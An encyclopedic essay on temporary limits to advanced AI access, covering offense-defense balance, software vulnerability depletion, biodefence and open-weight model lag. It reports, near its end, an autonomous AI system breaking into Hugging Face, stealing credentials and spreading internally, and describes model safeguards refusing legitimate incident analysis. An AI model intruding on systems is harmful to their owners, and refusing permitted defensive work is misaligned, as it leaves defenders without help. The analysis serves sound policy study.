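# Temporary Limits on Access to Advanced AI: Attacker Advantage, Defensive Milestones and Expiry Dates

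## Why attacker advantage is given as a reason to limit who gets advanced AI

A distribution limit is any rule or company decision that restricts who may use or download an AI model. One common reason developers and governments give for such limits is attacker advantage, meaning that a new model may make it easier to break into computers or build a biological weapon before anyone has strengthened the defences against those attacks. Some people who accept this reasoning conclude that a limit should last only as long as the advantage does. In the best-known case, the AI company Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skill, from the public in April 2026 while selected organisations used it to secure their software.

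### Dual use and the offense-defense balance

The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it covers goods with both civilian and military uses. In the debate about AI, it usually means that the same skill helps both attackers and defenders. A model that can find security flaws in code can help the software's owner fix them or help a criminal exploit them. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI describes cyber capabilities as inherently dual-use and infers that risk depends on the user as well as the model.

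To describe whether a dual-use technology helps attackers or defenders more, writers on AI borrow the term "offense-defense balance" from the study of war. It means the relative ease of attacking and of defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes an older definition: if a state must invest $3 million to defeat a state that has invested $1 million in its defence, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a more general measure, because attacks can succeed by degrees and the ratio may change as both sides spend more. They fix a level of expected success, find the smallest attacking investment A that reaches it against a defensive investment D, and calculate D/A. A larger number means an easier attack. In the $3 million example, D/A is one third.

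An offense-defense balance is always specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. A hospital facing a ransomware gang and a cloud company facing a foreign intelligence service can be in quite different positions even when the same AI models are on the market. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that defining a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable, since people use the phrase for several things, including the extent of damage, the difficulty of attack and the stability of relations between states.

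Offense-dominance means that the same capability or spending helps an attacker more than it helps a defender. An offense-dominance window is a limited period in which a new capability favours attackers because defences have not yet adapted.

Such a window can open in software. An attacker has to find a flaw in a popular program, write code that exploits it, and reach one machine that still has it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test that it breaks nothing else, release it, and get every organisation that runs the program to install it. Suppose finding the flaw takes either side ten days, writing the attack takes two more, and producing and installing the patch takes thirty. If AI cuts the finding to one day for both, the attacker's total falls from twelve days to three and the defender's from forty to thirty-one. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of when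 to release AI models, relies on this asymmetry, in which the extra steps turn an equal gain in AI capability into a smaller overall speed-up for the defender. Patches have for years taken weeks or months to be installed after release, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, whereas AI may let an attacker exploit a newly found flaw within minutes or hours.

In biology, attackers and defenders do different work. Someone who makes a pathogen needs one agent that spreads and harms. The defender needs a vaccine that works, trials to show that it does, factories, and a way of getting doses to millions of people, and the knowledge that produced the pathogen supplies none of these. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a related example, in which even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents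 that someone developed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, but the report treats the wider question as open. In software, by contrast, a tool that finds flaws is almost as useful for patching as for hacking, as Just Security points out, so the idea that a short delay lets defenders catch up is most plausible there.

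### Kinds of limit, from loosest to strictest

Open weights are the least restrictive form of access. A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it. Users can also remove its safeguards with further training. Open release places no limit on access, but it affects how long every other limit can keep a capability restricted, because the best open models trail the most advanced closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

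Hosted access with safeguards comes next. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and can monitor the public's requests, refuse some and cut off abusers. When Anthropic opened its Fable 5 model to the public in June 2026, it diverted some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that some legitimate security work would be diverted too.

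Under vetted access, users have to show who they are and what they do before they get the riskier capabilities. OpenAI offers members of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme versions of its models that refuse fewer security questions, and gives only the highest tiers a model it trained specifically for security work. It applies the same idea to biology in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, with the stated aim of having the most advanced AI give defenders a meaningful advantage. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one underlying model that the company sells at two levels of access, to everyone as Fable 5.2, with safeguards, and to vetted security teams and life scientists as Mythos 5.2.

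Defender-first access means giving a model to selected defenders before it becomes widely available. It is the natural form for a temporary limit because its definition includes a later, wider release. Anthropic gave the usual rationale in *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of its programme for sharing Mythos Preview. It argued that comparable capabilities would soon spread to people less careful with them, and that the skill that makes a model dangerous also makes it good at finding and fixing flaws.

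Full withholding means that only the developer, or only the developer and governments, can use a model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide for developers on using access to favour defenders, describes this as the extreme form of a "deny by default" approach, suited only to the highest-risk capabilities. Even for those, it recommends giving defenders some benefit, for instance by having the model's operator test other organisations' systems for them. If attackers steal a model or build their own while no defender benefits from one, the limit leaves defenders worse off.

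### The concentration-of-power objection

Under any limit stricter than open weights, some person or firm decides who gets access and keeps the capability while others go without it. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay against proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, argues that such rules would restrict the technology to a few companies and entrench their dominance. This concern is greater than it would be with a specialised weapon, because these models are general-purpose. The essay argues that whoever controls a model that mediates what people read and write can shape what they believe.

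By June 2026, developers were already deciding who got access to advanced AI. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that selective access also let developers make money from models they considered too risky to sell openly. OpenAI concedes that deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves is neither practical nor appropriate, and proposes objective tests such as identity checks instead. Those tests reduce the developer's discretion, but the developer still writes them.

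Governments gain power as well. A government that can review models or forbid their export can use those powers to punish a company it dislikes, and foreign countries that depend on American models learn that Washington can cut them off. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes both points. People who favour restraint share some of this concern. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which covers slowing development as well as limiting access, lists concentration of power among the main ways international restraint could do more harm than good.

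Limiting access to advanced AI puts the excluded firms at a measurable disadvantage. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large American firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms that Anthropic's terms excluded. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese firms, and the share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds from a starting rate of 1.4%. Disclosed flaws are only a proxy for security, since users may not install the fixes, and the two groups work under different disclosure rules. But if the firms with access gained anywhere near that much, the firms left out are at a similarly large disadvantage.

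The standard reply is that a limit can be temporary. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that AI could soon help people carry out catastrophic attacks and that society is not ready to prevent them. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely stop such models from spreading, a policy she expects to be both ineffective and "freedom-damaging". She prefers modest delays that lengthen what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare before a foreseen capability becomes widespread. Even the Stimson Center essay allows that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. This reply accepts that the objection applies while a limit is in place but not afterwards, so its strength depends on the reasons for expecting the limit to end.

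### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the case for a temporary limit runs as follows.

1. Some new capabilities help attackers before they help defenders.
2. That advantage fades as defences mature.
3. A limit delays attackers more than it delays defenders.
4. People can recognise the end of the window.
5. Whoever imposed the limit will then lift it.

Therefore developers or governments should limit access to those capabilities until the window ends, and no longer.

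Premises 1 and 3 support having a limit, while 2, 4 and 5 support calling it temporary. Someone who accepts only 1 and 3 has an argument for a restriction with no set end. Even someone who accepts all five must weigh the limit against the loss of whatever else the model would have done for people during that time.

If premise 1 fails, there is no period of attacker advantage to wait out, and a limit deprives defenders of useful tools without any benefit. For lower-risk capabilities, *Asymmetry by Design* recommends open access and active promotion instead. The premise covers only some capabilities, so its supporters have to establish it case by case, and evidence about hacking does not establish it for chemistry.

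If instead premise 2 fails and the attacker's advantage never fades, a limit with an expiry date only delays the harm. The limit should then be permanent, or its supporters should stop justifying it as temporary. But a permanent limit is hard to maintain because the cost of reaching any given level of AI capability keeps falling. Toner observes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later, so a permanent limit would have to grow more invasive each year while working less well. The alternative is protection that does not depend on controlling the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment. If these measures work well enough, defences will have matured and premise 2 will hold after all.

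Premise 3 is the easiest to take for granted. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that a limit holds back only those who lack a substitute, meaning another way to get roughly the same capability. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal the weights, train a copy on the original's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. A small hospital's IT department will probably do none of these. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders, the limit gives the attackers more time with the capability while their targets lack it.

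The developer may still have reason not to publish the weights. Commey distinguishes sophisticated attackers from opportunistic ones, who misuse whatever is easy to get. Opportunists have few substitutes for the model, so open release gives them nearly its full benefit, and enough of them could do harm that outweighs everything defenders gain. Defender-first access is meant to make the premise hold by exempting some defenders from the delay. In Commey's model, it gives them an exclusive head start only if they have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. It also protects only what the chosen defenders look after, and Just Security raises concerns about the schools, hospitals and utilities outside the programmes, some of which run old systems with no patch.

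If premise 4 is wrong and nobody can recognise the end of the window, something else has to end the limit. A fixed date would end it whether or not the defences are ready, while relying on the developer's judgement would leave the decision to a firm with money at stake. The end of the window is hard to recognise partly because people mean so many different things by the offense-defense balance that it is difficult to choose what to measure. In April 2026 Anthropic tied the wider release of Mythos-class models to progress on safeguards that detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Because that condition applies to the model, Anthropic could meet it while much of the world's software still had the flaws, or fail to meet it long after defenders had repaired them.

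Premise 5 is a prediction about how firms and governments will behave, and the reply to the concentration-of-power objection depends on it. A company that earns money from exclusive access has a reason to conclude that the limit is still needed, and so does an agency that has gained leverage over the company. If they keep the limit after its justification has gone, the objection applies in full. Even lifting the limit may not undo all its effects, since customers and contracts won in the meantime can stay with the companies that had access. The risk that the limit will outlast its justification therefore matters to the decision to impose it as well as to the later decision to end it. A supporter who sees a one-in-five chance that a temporary limit will become permanent should count a fifth of the harm of a permanent one at the start.

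## Whether an attacker's advantage fades with time

The second premise of the argument is that an attacker's advantage fades as defences mature. This is probably true in some fields, but in others the advantage may last indefinitely, or attackers may never have had the advantage that people inferred.

An attacker's advantage is transitional if defenders can eventually remove it by doing more of what they already do. That requires a limited number of ways to attack, a defence that works against each of them, and enough money and labour to put those defences in place faster than new ways to attack appear. If any of these requirements is permanently unmet, the advantage is structural. There is no advantage if attacking was never easier than defending and only seemed so because people hear about the attacks that succeed.

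In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) doubts that cyberspace favours attackers as much as policymakers assume. Slayton examines Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, and argues that analysts have to weigh what an operation is worth to each side as well as what it costs. The balance also depends heavily on how capable each side's organisations are, and attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical equipment. But an AI model that can do expert work gives attackers some of the organisational skill they used to lack, so an advantage that did not exist in 2017 could exist now.

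*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* questions whether a single overall balance is worth defining and argues that the goal is to strengthen defence whichever side has the advantage. That is reasonable advice for funding research, but setting an end date for a restriction requires a view on how long an attacker's advantage will last, at least for one kind of attack on one kind of target.

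### Why growth can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked how the balance between attacker and defender changes when both invest more but the ratio between their investments stays the same. A border wall is the simplest example. If the defender can afford to wall off only half the border, the wall helps little because the attacker can go round it. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and closes that route. France's Maginot Line, which did not extend along the Belgian border, may be a real example. Cost was a significant reason for the gap, and if both sides had had twice the resources, the defence might have fared notably better against the German invasion of 1940.

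Their software model works in a similar way. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. Let N be the number of flaws in a program, A the number that the attacker's effort is enough to find, and D the same for the defender. Each side finds flaws at random and independently of the other. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is then:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

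The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share of all flaws the defender has missed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and both sides improve at the same rate.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Attacker's zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 30 | 70% | 21 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 70 | 30% | 21 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

The attackers' stock of zero-days grows until each side has found half the flaws, then shrinks. A tool that takes both sides from 10 finds to 50 nearly triples the stock from 9, and a later tool that takes both from 50 to 90 returns it to 9. If only the defenders get the better tools and reach 90 while the attackers stay at 10, the attackers keep a single zero-day, which is why defender-first access is attractive.

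Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this rise and fall. First, fully covering a route of attack must stop attacks along it. Second, a defender who invests enough must be able to cover every route. Third, lower levels of investment must leave gaps that an attacker can exploit. Fourth, the attacker must gain something from getting through a single gap and fail if it gets through none.

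Missile defence probably fails the condition about covering every route. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying its target, and every surviving missile hits. On average, five missiles hit the ship in an attack of ten, and 50 in an attack of 100. The ship could prevent this only by firing so many interceptors that they would start to get in one another's way. The attacker's advantage here is structural, and it grows as both sides build more.

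The software model leaves out several things that affect how long an advantage lasts, including whether both sides tend to find the same flaws. If they do, the attacker has fewer zero-days. AI tools may well lead both sides to the same flaws. etn.se's *New problem* reports that software maintainers can now receive reports of the same flaw several days in a row.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Suppose the program gains 20 flaws a year, and each year defenders find and fix half of all its flaws. The number of flaws falls from 100 to 60, then to 40, 30 and 25, and levels off at 20. If defenders fix 90% a year, it levels off at about two. Better tools greatly reduce the attacker's opportunities, but some remain as long as programmers make mistakes.

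Defenders also have to spend the money. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an attacker who invests something will always have the advantage over a defender who invests nothing. The most powerful AI tools need a lot of computation, and *Tipping the Scales* (2025) suggests that even a willing defender may be unable to afford them for all of its systems, while an attacker can pay to examine one part. Such a defender would never reach the lower rows of the table. The problem is likely to be worst with the newest tools, since older capabilities get cheaper.

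### Whether software flaws run out

If the program had a million flaws instead of 100, and the attacker and defender each found 100, practically all of the attacker's 100 would remain zero-days. Years of patching would make almost no difference. Security researchers have argued for two decades about which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used a public database of flaws as it stood in May 2003 to test whether the flaws in a program run out. If they do, people should find fewer of them as a release gets older. Regressions for four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, showed no significant decline. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, only one of the four years, 1999, showed a clear fall. The estimate most favourable to a decline, which ignored a known bias towards finding one,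 gave undiscovered flaws a half-life of roughly two and a half to three and a half years. Severe flaws ran out no faster than minor ones.

Rescorla concluded that if the stock of flaws hardly shrinks, an attacker is unlikely ever to find the particular flaw that a defender has just found. In that case, publishing the flaw with a patch helps attackers target everyone who is slow to install the patch, and barely reduces the number of other flaws they can find.

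Failing to detect a decline is weak evidence that there is none, and Rescorla acknowledged that the data were in bad shape. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter followed the operating system OpenBSD through fifteen versions and seven and a half years, and found strong statistical evidence that people were reporting fewer flaws in its original code over time. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable with age, although newer code was not necessarily safer. The developers of both take security unusually seriously, so neglected software may not follow the same pattern.

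The security expert Dan Geer has asked whether software flaws can be counted like frogs in a pond. Biologists can estimate a population by removing the animals they catch and seeing how many fewer they catch the next time. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* applies this method to software. If one team finds n₁ flaws and an equally good team then finds n₂ of those that are left, the estimated original number is n₁² / (n₁ − n₂). If the teams find 80 and then 60, the estimate is 320 flaws. For a hypothetical AI search that finds 800 and then 720, it is 8,000. The method works only if the two searches are equally good. A second team with a better model may find more flaws than the first, and the formula then gives a meaningless negative number. AI models improved so quickly in 2026 that this is a real obstacle to settling the dispute.

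The optimists' best evidence that year came from Firefox. After fixing 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview, Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite". It reasoned that programmers design Firefox in separate parts so that people can understand it, and that the model had found nothing an elite human researcher could not have found. Attackers used to benefit from flaws that only people could find, because they could spend months looking for just one. A model that matches the best researchers removes that benefit. Mozilla also warned that if AI-written code outgrows human understanding, flaws may multiply as fast as the ability to find them improves.

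MTS's *Cybersecurity after Mythos* similarly infers from OpenBSD that the supply of flaws is limited. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw there, which some commentators took as a sign that flaws never run out. MTS argues that if the supply were endless, such a strong model would have found something like a thousand old flaws.

Estimates of defenders' progress are guesswork. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on what Mythos Preview means for security, estimates that Mythos Preview and earlier tools found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the code they examined, partly because nobody had searched most of that code before. If attackers had also found 75%, the formula would leave them with about 19 zero-days out of 100 flaws, not far below the peak of 25. The estimate is reassuring only if attackers have found a much smaller share of the flaws than defenders have.

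The data-transfer tool curl, which runs on billions of devices, is a harder test because experts had already examined it so often. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, suggested on the blog daniel.haxx.se (2026) that once tools have found nearly all the old flaws, they should turn up only recent ones. The average age of curl's reported vulnerabilities would then fall, but by April 2026 it had not begun to. In May Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability in curl, but others then searched harder. According to AISLE (2026), which sells AI security tools, a later release had 18, the most ever. AISLE had itself found the oldest vulnerability reported in curl.

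By November, curl looked more like a program running out of serious flaws. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, of which the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains why they confirmed so few. Stenberg also mentions in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026* that Anthropic had found a high-severity flaw not long before.

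The two sides may be right about different flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, writes that AI tools keep trying combinations of curl's options, of which there are almost infinitely many, and finding faults that hardly any real user would meet. Trivial flaws may be practically endless while serious ones in well-examined code run low. Rescorla's result for severe flaws is evidence against serious flaws running low, but it dates from before anyone could search whole programs cheaply. Schneier on Security (2026) predicted in September that the number of reported flaws would keep rising, then fall as AI tools ran out of flaws to find, but said the height and timing of the peak were unknown.

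### A difficult transition before any lasting advantage

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic says it hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders". It describes checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck, and expects many rival developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided they can patch quickly and get the patches to users.

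A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI tools can use it to work out an attack, so each fix briefly endangers people who have not yet installed it. Attackers used to lack the time to exploit most of these flaws. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* notes that about 4,000 flaws were rated "critical" in 2025, while the US cybersecurity agency added only about 240 to its list of flaws under active attack. If AI removes that limit on attackers' time, a large search for flaws by defenders could make users less safe before it makes them safer. The essay predicts a rough period in 2026 and 2027, and a longer one for old devices that never receive updates.

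Critics also doubt that a restricted programme can find enough of the flaws. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that fifty companies cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community, and that Anthropic will miss flaws in software that hospitals and power grids depend on. Just Security argues that withholding the model "only buys time" in any case.

Attackers would still have other ways in even if zero-days were eliminated. According to MTS, most security incidents have more ordinary causes, such as deceptive emails. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* is most pessimistic about AI agents that break into a live network and work their way through it. Many small organisations have been safe mainly because they were not worth a skilled attacker's time, and cheap agents take that protection away. The essay predicts that this problem will last long after zero-days become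 scarce. If developers justify a limit by the threat of zero-days, it could therefore end within a few years, but a limit justified by live intrusions may have no natural end.

### Biology

Defences have a harder time catching up with attackers in biology than in software. A software company can copy a patch to every user at almost no cost, but people have to manufacture, install and maintain most biological defences. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, but their conditions help identify which defences could close the gap. An attacker can choose or design any of a vast number of agents, so preparing a separate countermeasure for each is like patching the program with a million flaws. But those agents reach people by only a few routes, mainly air, surfaces, food and water. A defence that blocks a route works against every agent that uses it, including new ones.

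Synthesis screening could probably mature soonest. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with the sequences of known dangerous agents and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers already do this, and laws could get most of the others to do so within a few years. But screening works only while attackers need a supplier, and benchtop machines let laboratories make DNA themselves. AI design tools may also produce harmful sequences that do not closely resemble those of known agents, so companies would have to keep improving their checks.

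Earlier detection is also possible within years, because the main method, sequencing genetic material in wastewater and in samples from travellers, already exists. Detecting an outbreak earlier lets every other defence start sooner, though it prevents no infections by itself.

Vaccines take longer to help. In 2020, about eleven months passed between the publication of the coronavirus genome and the first authorisations based on large trials. Governments and vaccine funders have since adopted a goal of cutting this to 100 days. Even in 100 days, infections that double every five days grow about a millionfold, and factories then have to produce billions of doses. AI can speed up vaccine design, but in 2020 design took days, while trials and manufacturing took most of the year.

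Air filtration and germ-killing ultraviolet light come closest to covering a whole route of attack, because they work on airborne agents without anyone identifying them first. They would have to be installed in schools, offices, shops and trains, and owners seldom refit a building's ventilation. Without a legal requirement and public money, wide coverage would probably take decades.

Some authors do not expect the gap to close. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* argues that society can often protect itself because the leading developers have better models and more computing power than the people who misuse older ones. It says this protection may fail in fields that inherently favour attack, such as biotechnology, where the spread of a capability may pose an unacceptable risk. The lead also disappears if models approach a ceiling on performance, because defenders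 then have no better model to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that building AI for defence can speed up attackers too. For example, a model that predicts which mutations would escape a vaccine helps both vaccine designers and anyone who wants to defeat the vaccine.

This pessimism is well founded for defences that target one agent at a time. It is less justified for filtration and protective equipment, which could in principle make an attacker's better design tools matter much less. But those defences spread slowly because they depend on construction and public spending, and a limit of a few months would expire before most building owners had replaced a filter.

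## How long a limit delays attackers, and whether it delays defenders too

A limit of a few months helps only if attackers spend most of that time without the capability while defenders prepare. The argument's third premise, that a limit delays attackers more than defenders, therefore depends partly on how soon attackers can build, download or steal a substitute, and falling costs keep shortening that time.

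### Why a given capability gets cheaper each year

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* attributes the falling cost of training to two trends. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months because algorithms improved. The paper combines these trends in the formula p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money spent on training, f_h converts money into computation, and f_a converts computation into performance p. Both functions improve over time, so reaching the same performance takes less money.

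If both rates held, the cost of training a model to a given level of capability would halve about every six and a half months. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $28 million a year later and about $2 million after three years. The paper's historical examples roughly fit this rate. Training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

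The paper distinguishes an access effect, by which more developers can afford a given capability each year, from a performance effect, by which every developer gets a better model for the same money. The access effect restricts how long a limit can delay attackers. The performance effect may keep defenders ahead if they have the newest models.

If someone else publishes the weights of a capable model, attackers pay only to run it, and that is getting cheaper too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, compared prices on hacking tasks that an older closed model and a newer open one both solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released four months later, cost $6.12. In another pairing, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the Chinese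 model DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These are advertised prices, so part of the difference may be profit margin.

### Fixed-capability targets and adaptation buffers

In 2025, Toner used this trend to distinguish policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the best models at the time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid. Frontier models cost more each year, so few developers can build them and a government can keep track of those few. A fixed capability becomes cheaper each year, so the number of people to watch keeps growing. Policies to prevent terrorism are of the second kind, because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough for the attack.

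Toner imagines a world in which bomb-makers need less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

The essay responded to a proposal by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights against theft and building safeguards into the models. The case for so strict a policy is that a single successful attack could kill thousands or even millions of people, and a delay only postpones it. Toner sees a possible place for each of the three measures, but not as a way to hold back a fixed capability indefinitely. Chip export controls can restrict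 who builds a computing cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips, but they cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders have time to adapt.

That is close to Toner's own proposal, which is to lengthen the adaptation buffer and make full use of it. Suppose researchers clearly foresee a capability in January, a leading developer reaches it in July, and it becomes widely available the following January. The buffer is twelve months. A limit tries to lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, and a three-month delay would make it fifteen months. Researchers could also add three months by foreseeing the capability that much earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a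 model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. Earlier warning doesn't restrict anyone's access to the model, so it is worth having even if premise 3 is false.

Toner doesn't claim that this will be enough. If AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years, perhaps alongside economic or geopolitical turmoil, she is pessimistic about society's chances. Even a single buffer could be too short if someone finds a technique that makes already available models much better at hacking, or if the operators of critical infrastructure find it extremely hard to overhaul their security. Toner also confines the argument to misuse. Societies have often adapted to dangerous tools in the hands of bad actors, but they have no experience of machines more capable than people.

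### Preparations that do not need the restricted model

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) offers a way to decide how to use the time a limit provides. It divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use does some initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Limits on access act before the capability spreads. Adaptation takes the spread as given and acts on the last three stages, by avoiding dangerous uses, defending against them and remedying the damage.

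Countries can help avoid AI-assisted cyberattacks on power grids by agreeing to prosecute hackers across borders, so that fewer people try. Grid operators can defend against these attacks by sharing information about threats and using AI to strengthen their networks, so that fewer attempts succeed. If part of a grid goes down anyway, spare capacity and rapid repair plans shorten the blackout, and compensation schemes spread the cost.

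Most of these preparations do not require an advanced AI model, so a limit on access does not delay them. CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), by two researchers at Georgetown University, argues that many of the most urgent fixes for critical infrastructure have nothing to do with AI. Much of the difficulty is installing patches on fragile, understaffed systems that have to run continuously. Premise 3 is therefore easiest to defend where preparation is mainly work of this kind, and hardest where defenders need the restricted model itself.

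### How far open-weight models lag behind

AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged closed models by six to ten months.

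A later estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is no shorter. It puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months before. Barry uses an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, so the difference from AISI's figure may come from the method. For AI capabilities in general, Ferren's June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, cited estimates that China's leading models were roughly three to eight months behind America's. CyberScoop mentions early research suggesting that GLM-5.2 might already equal the latest closed models at hacking, but AISI's tests contradict this.

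In June, Anthropic forecast that many rivals would match Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, which implies a longer lag of eight to fourteen months from the model's appearance in April. But a forecast about many developers doesn't establish when the first of them will publish its weights, and one such release would end the delay for anyone who can run the model.

The most detailed evidence on whether an open-weight model has caught up with Mythos Preview comes from joint tests of Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. One test simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed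 it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, which is the most serious outcome. The leading closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

An open-weight model repeated one of Mythos Preview's achievements three months later, but unreliably. Neither that result nor GLM-5.3's place on Epoch's index establishes that an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview. If the lag of six to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have been due in October or November 2026. However, AISI cautions that its results cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

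Past lags may also be a poor guide because many of the closed models in these comparisons were sold to the public. Rivals could train their own models on those models' answers, a practice called distillation, which Ferren wants the US government to prevent. Withholding a model gives rivals less to copy, so it may lengthen the lag somewhat. It would not delay people who gain access to the model without permission, and Ferren mentions reports that unauthorised parties had done this with restricted models.

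The best closed models have meanwhile moved well beyond Mythos Preview. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately left open route. OpenAI's two newest models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the summer, never did. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A defender with similar access would be well ahead of an attacker who had only the equivalent of Mythos Preview, but the public version might refuse to do a defender's work.

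### Safeguards that stop defenders

In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI system used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. To reconstruct it, staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, and they first sent the log to leading models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran the model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis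 in hours, when it would usually take days.

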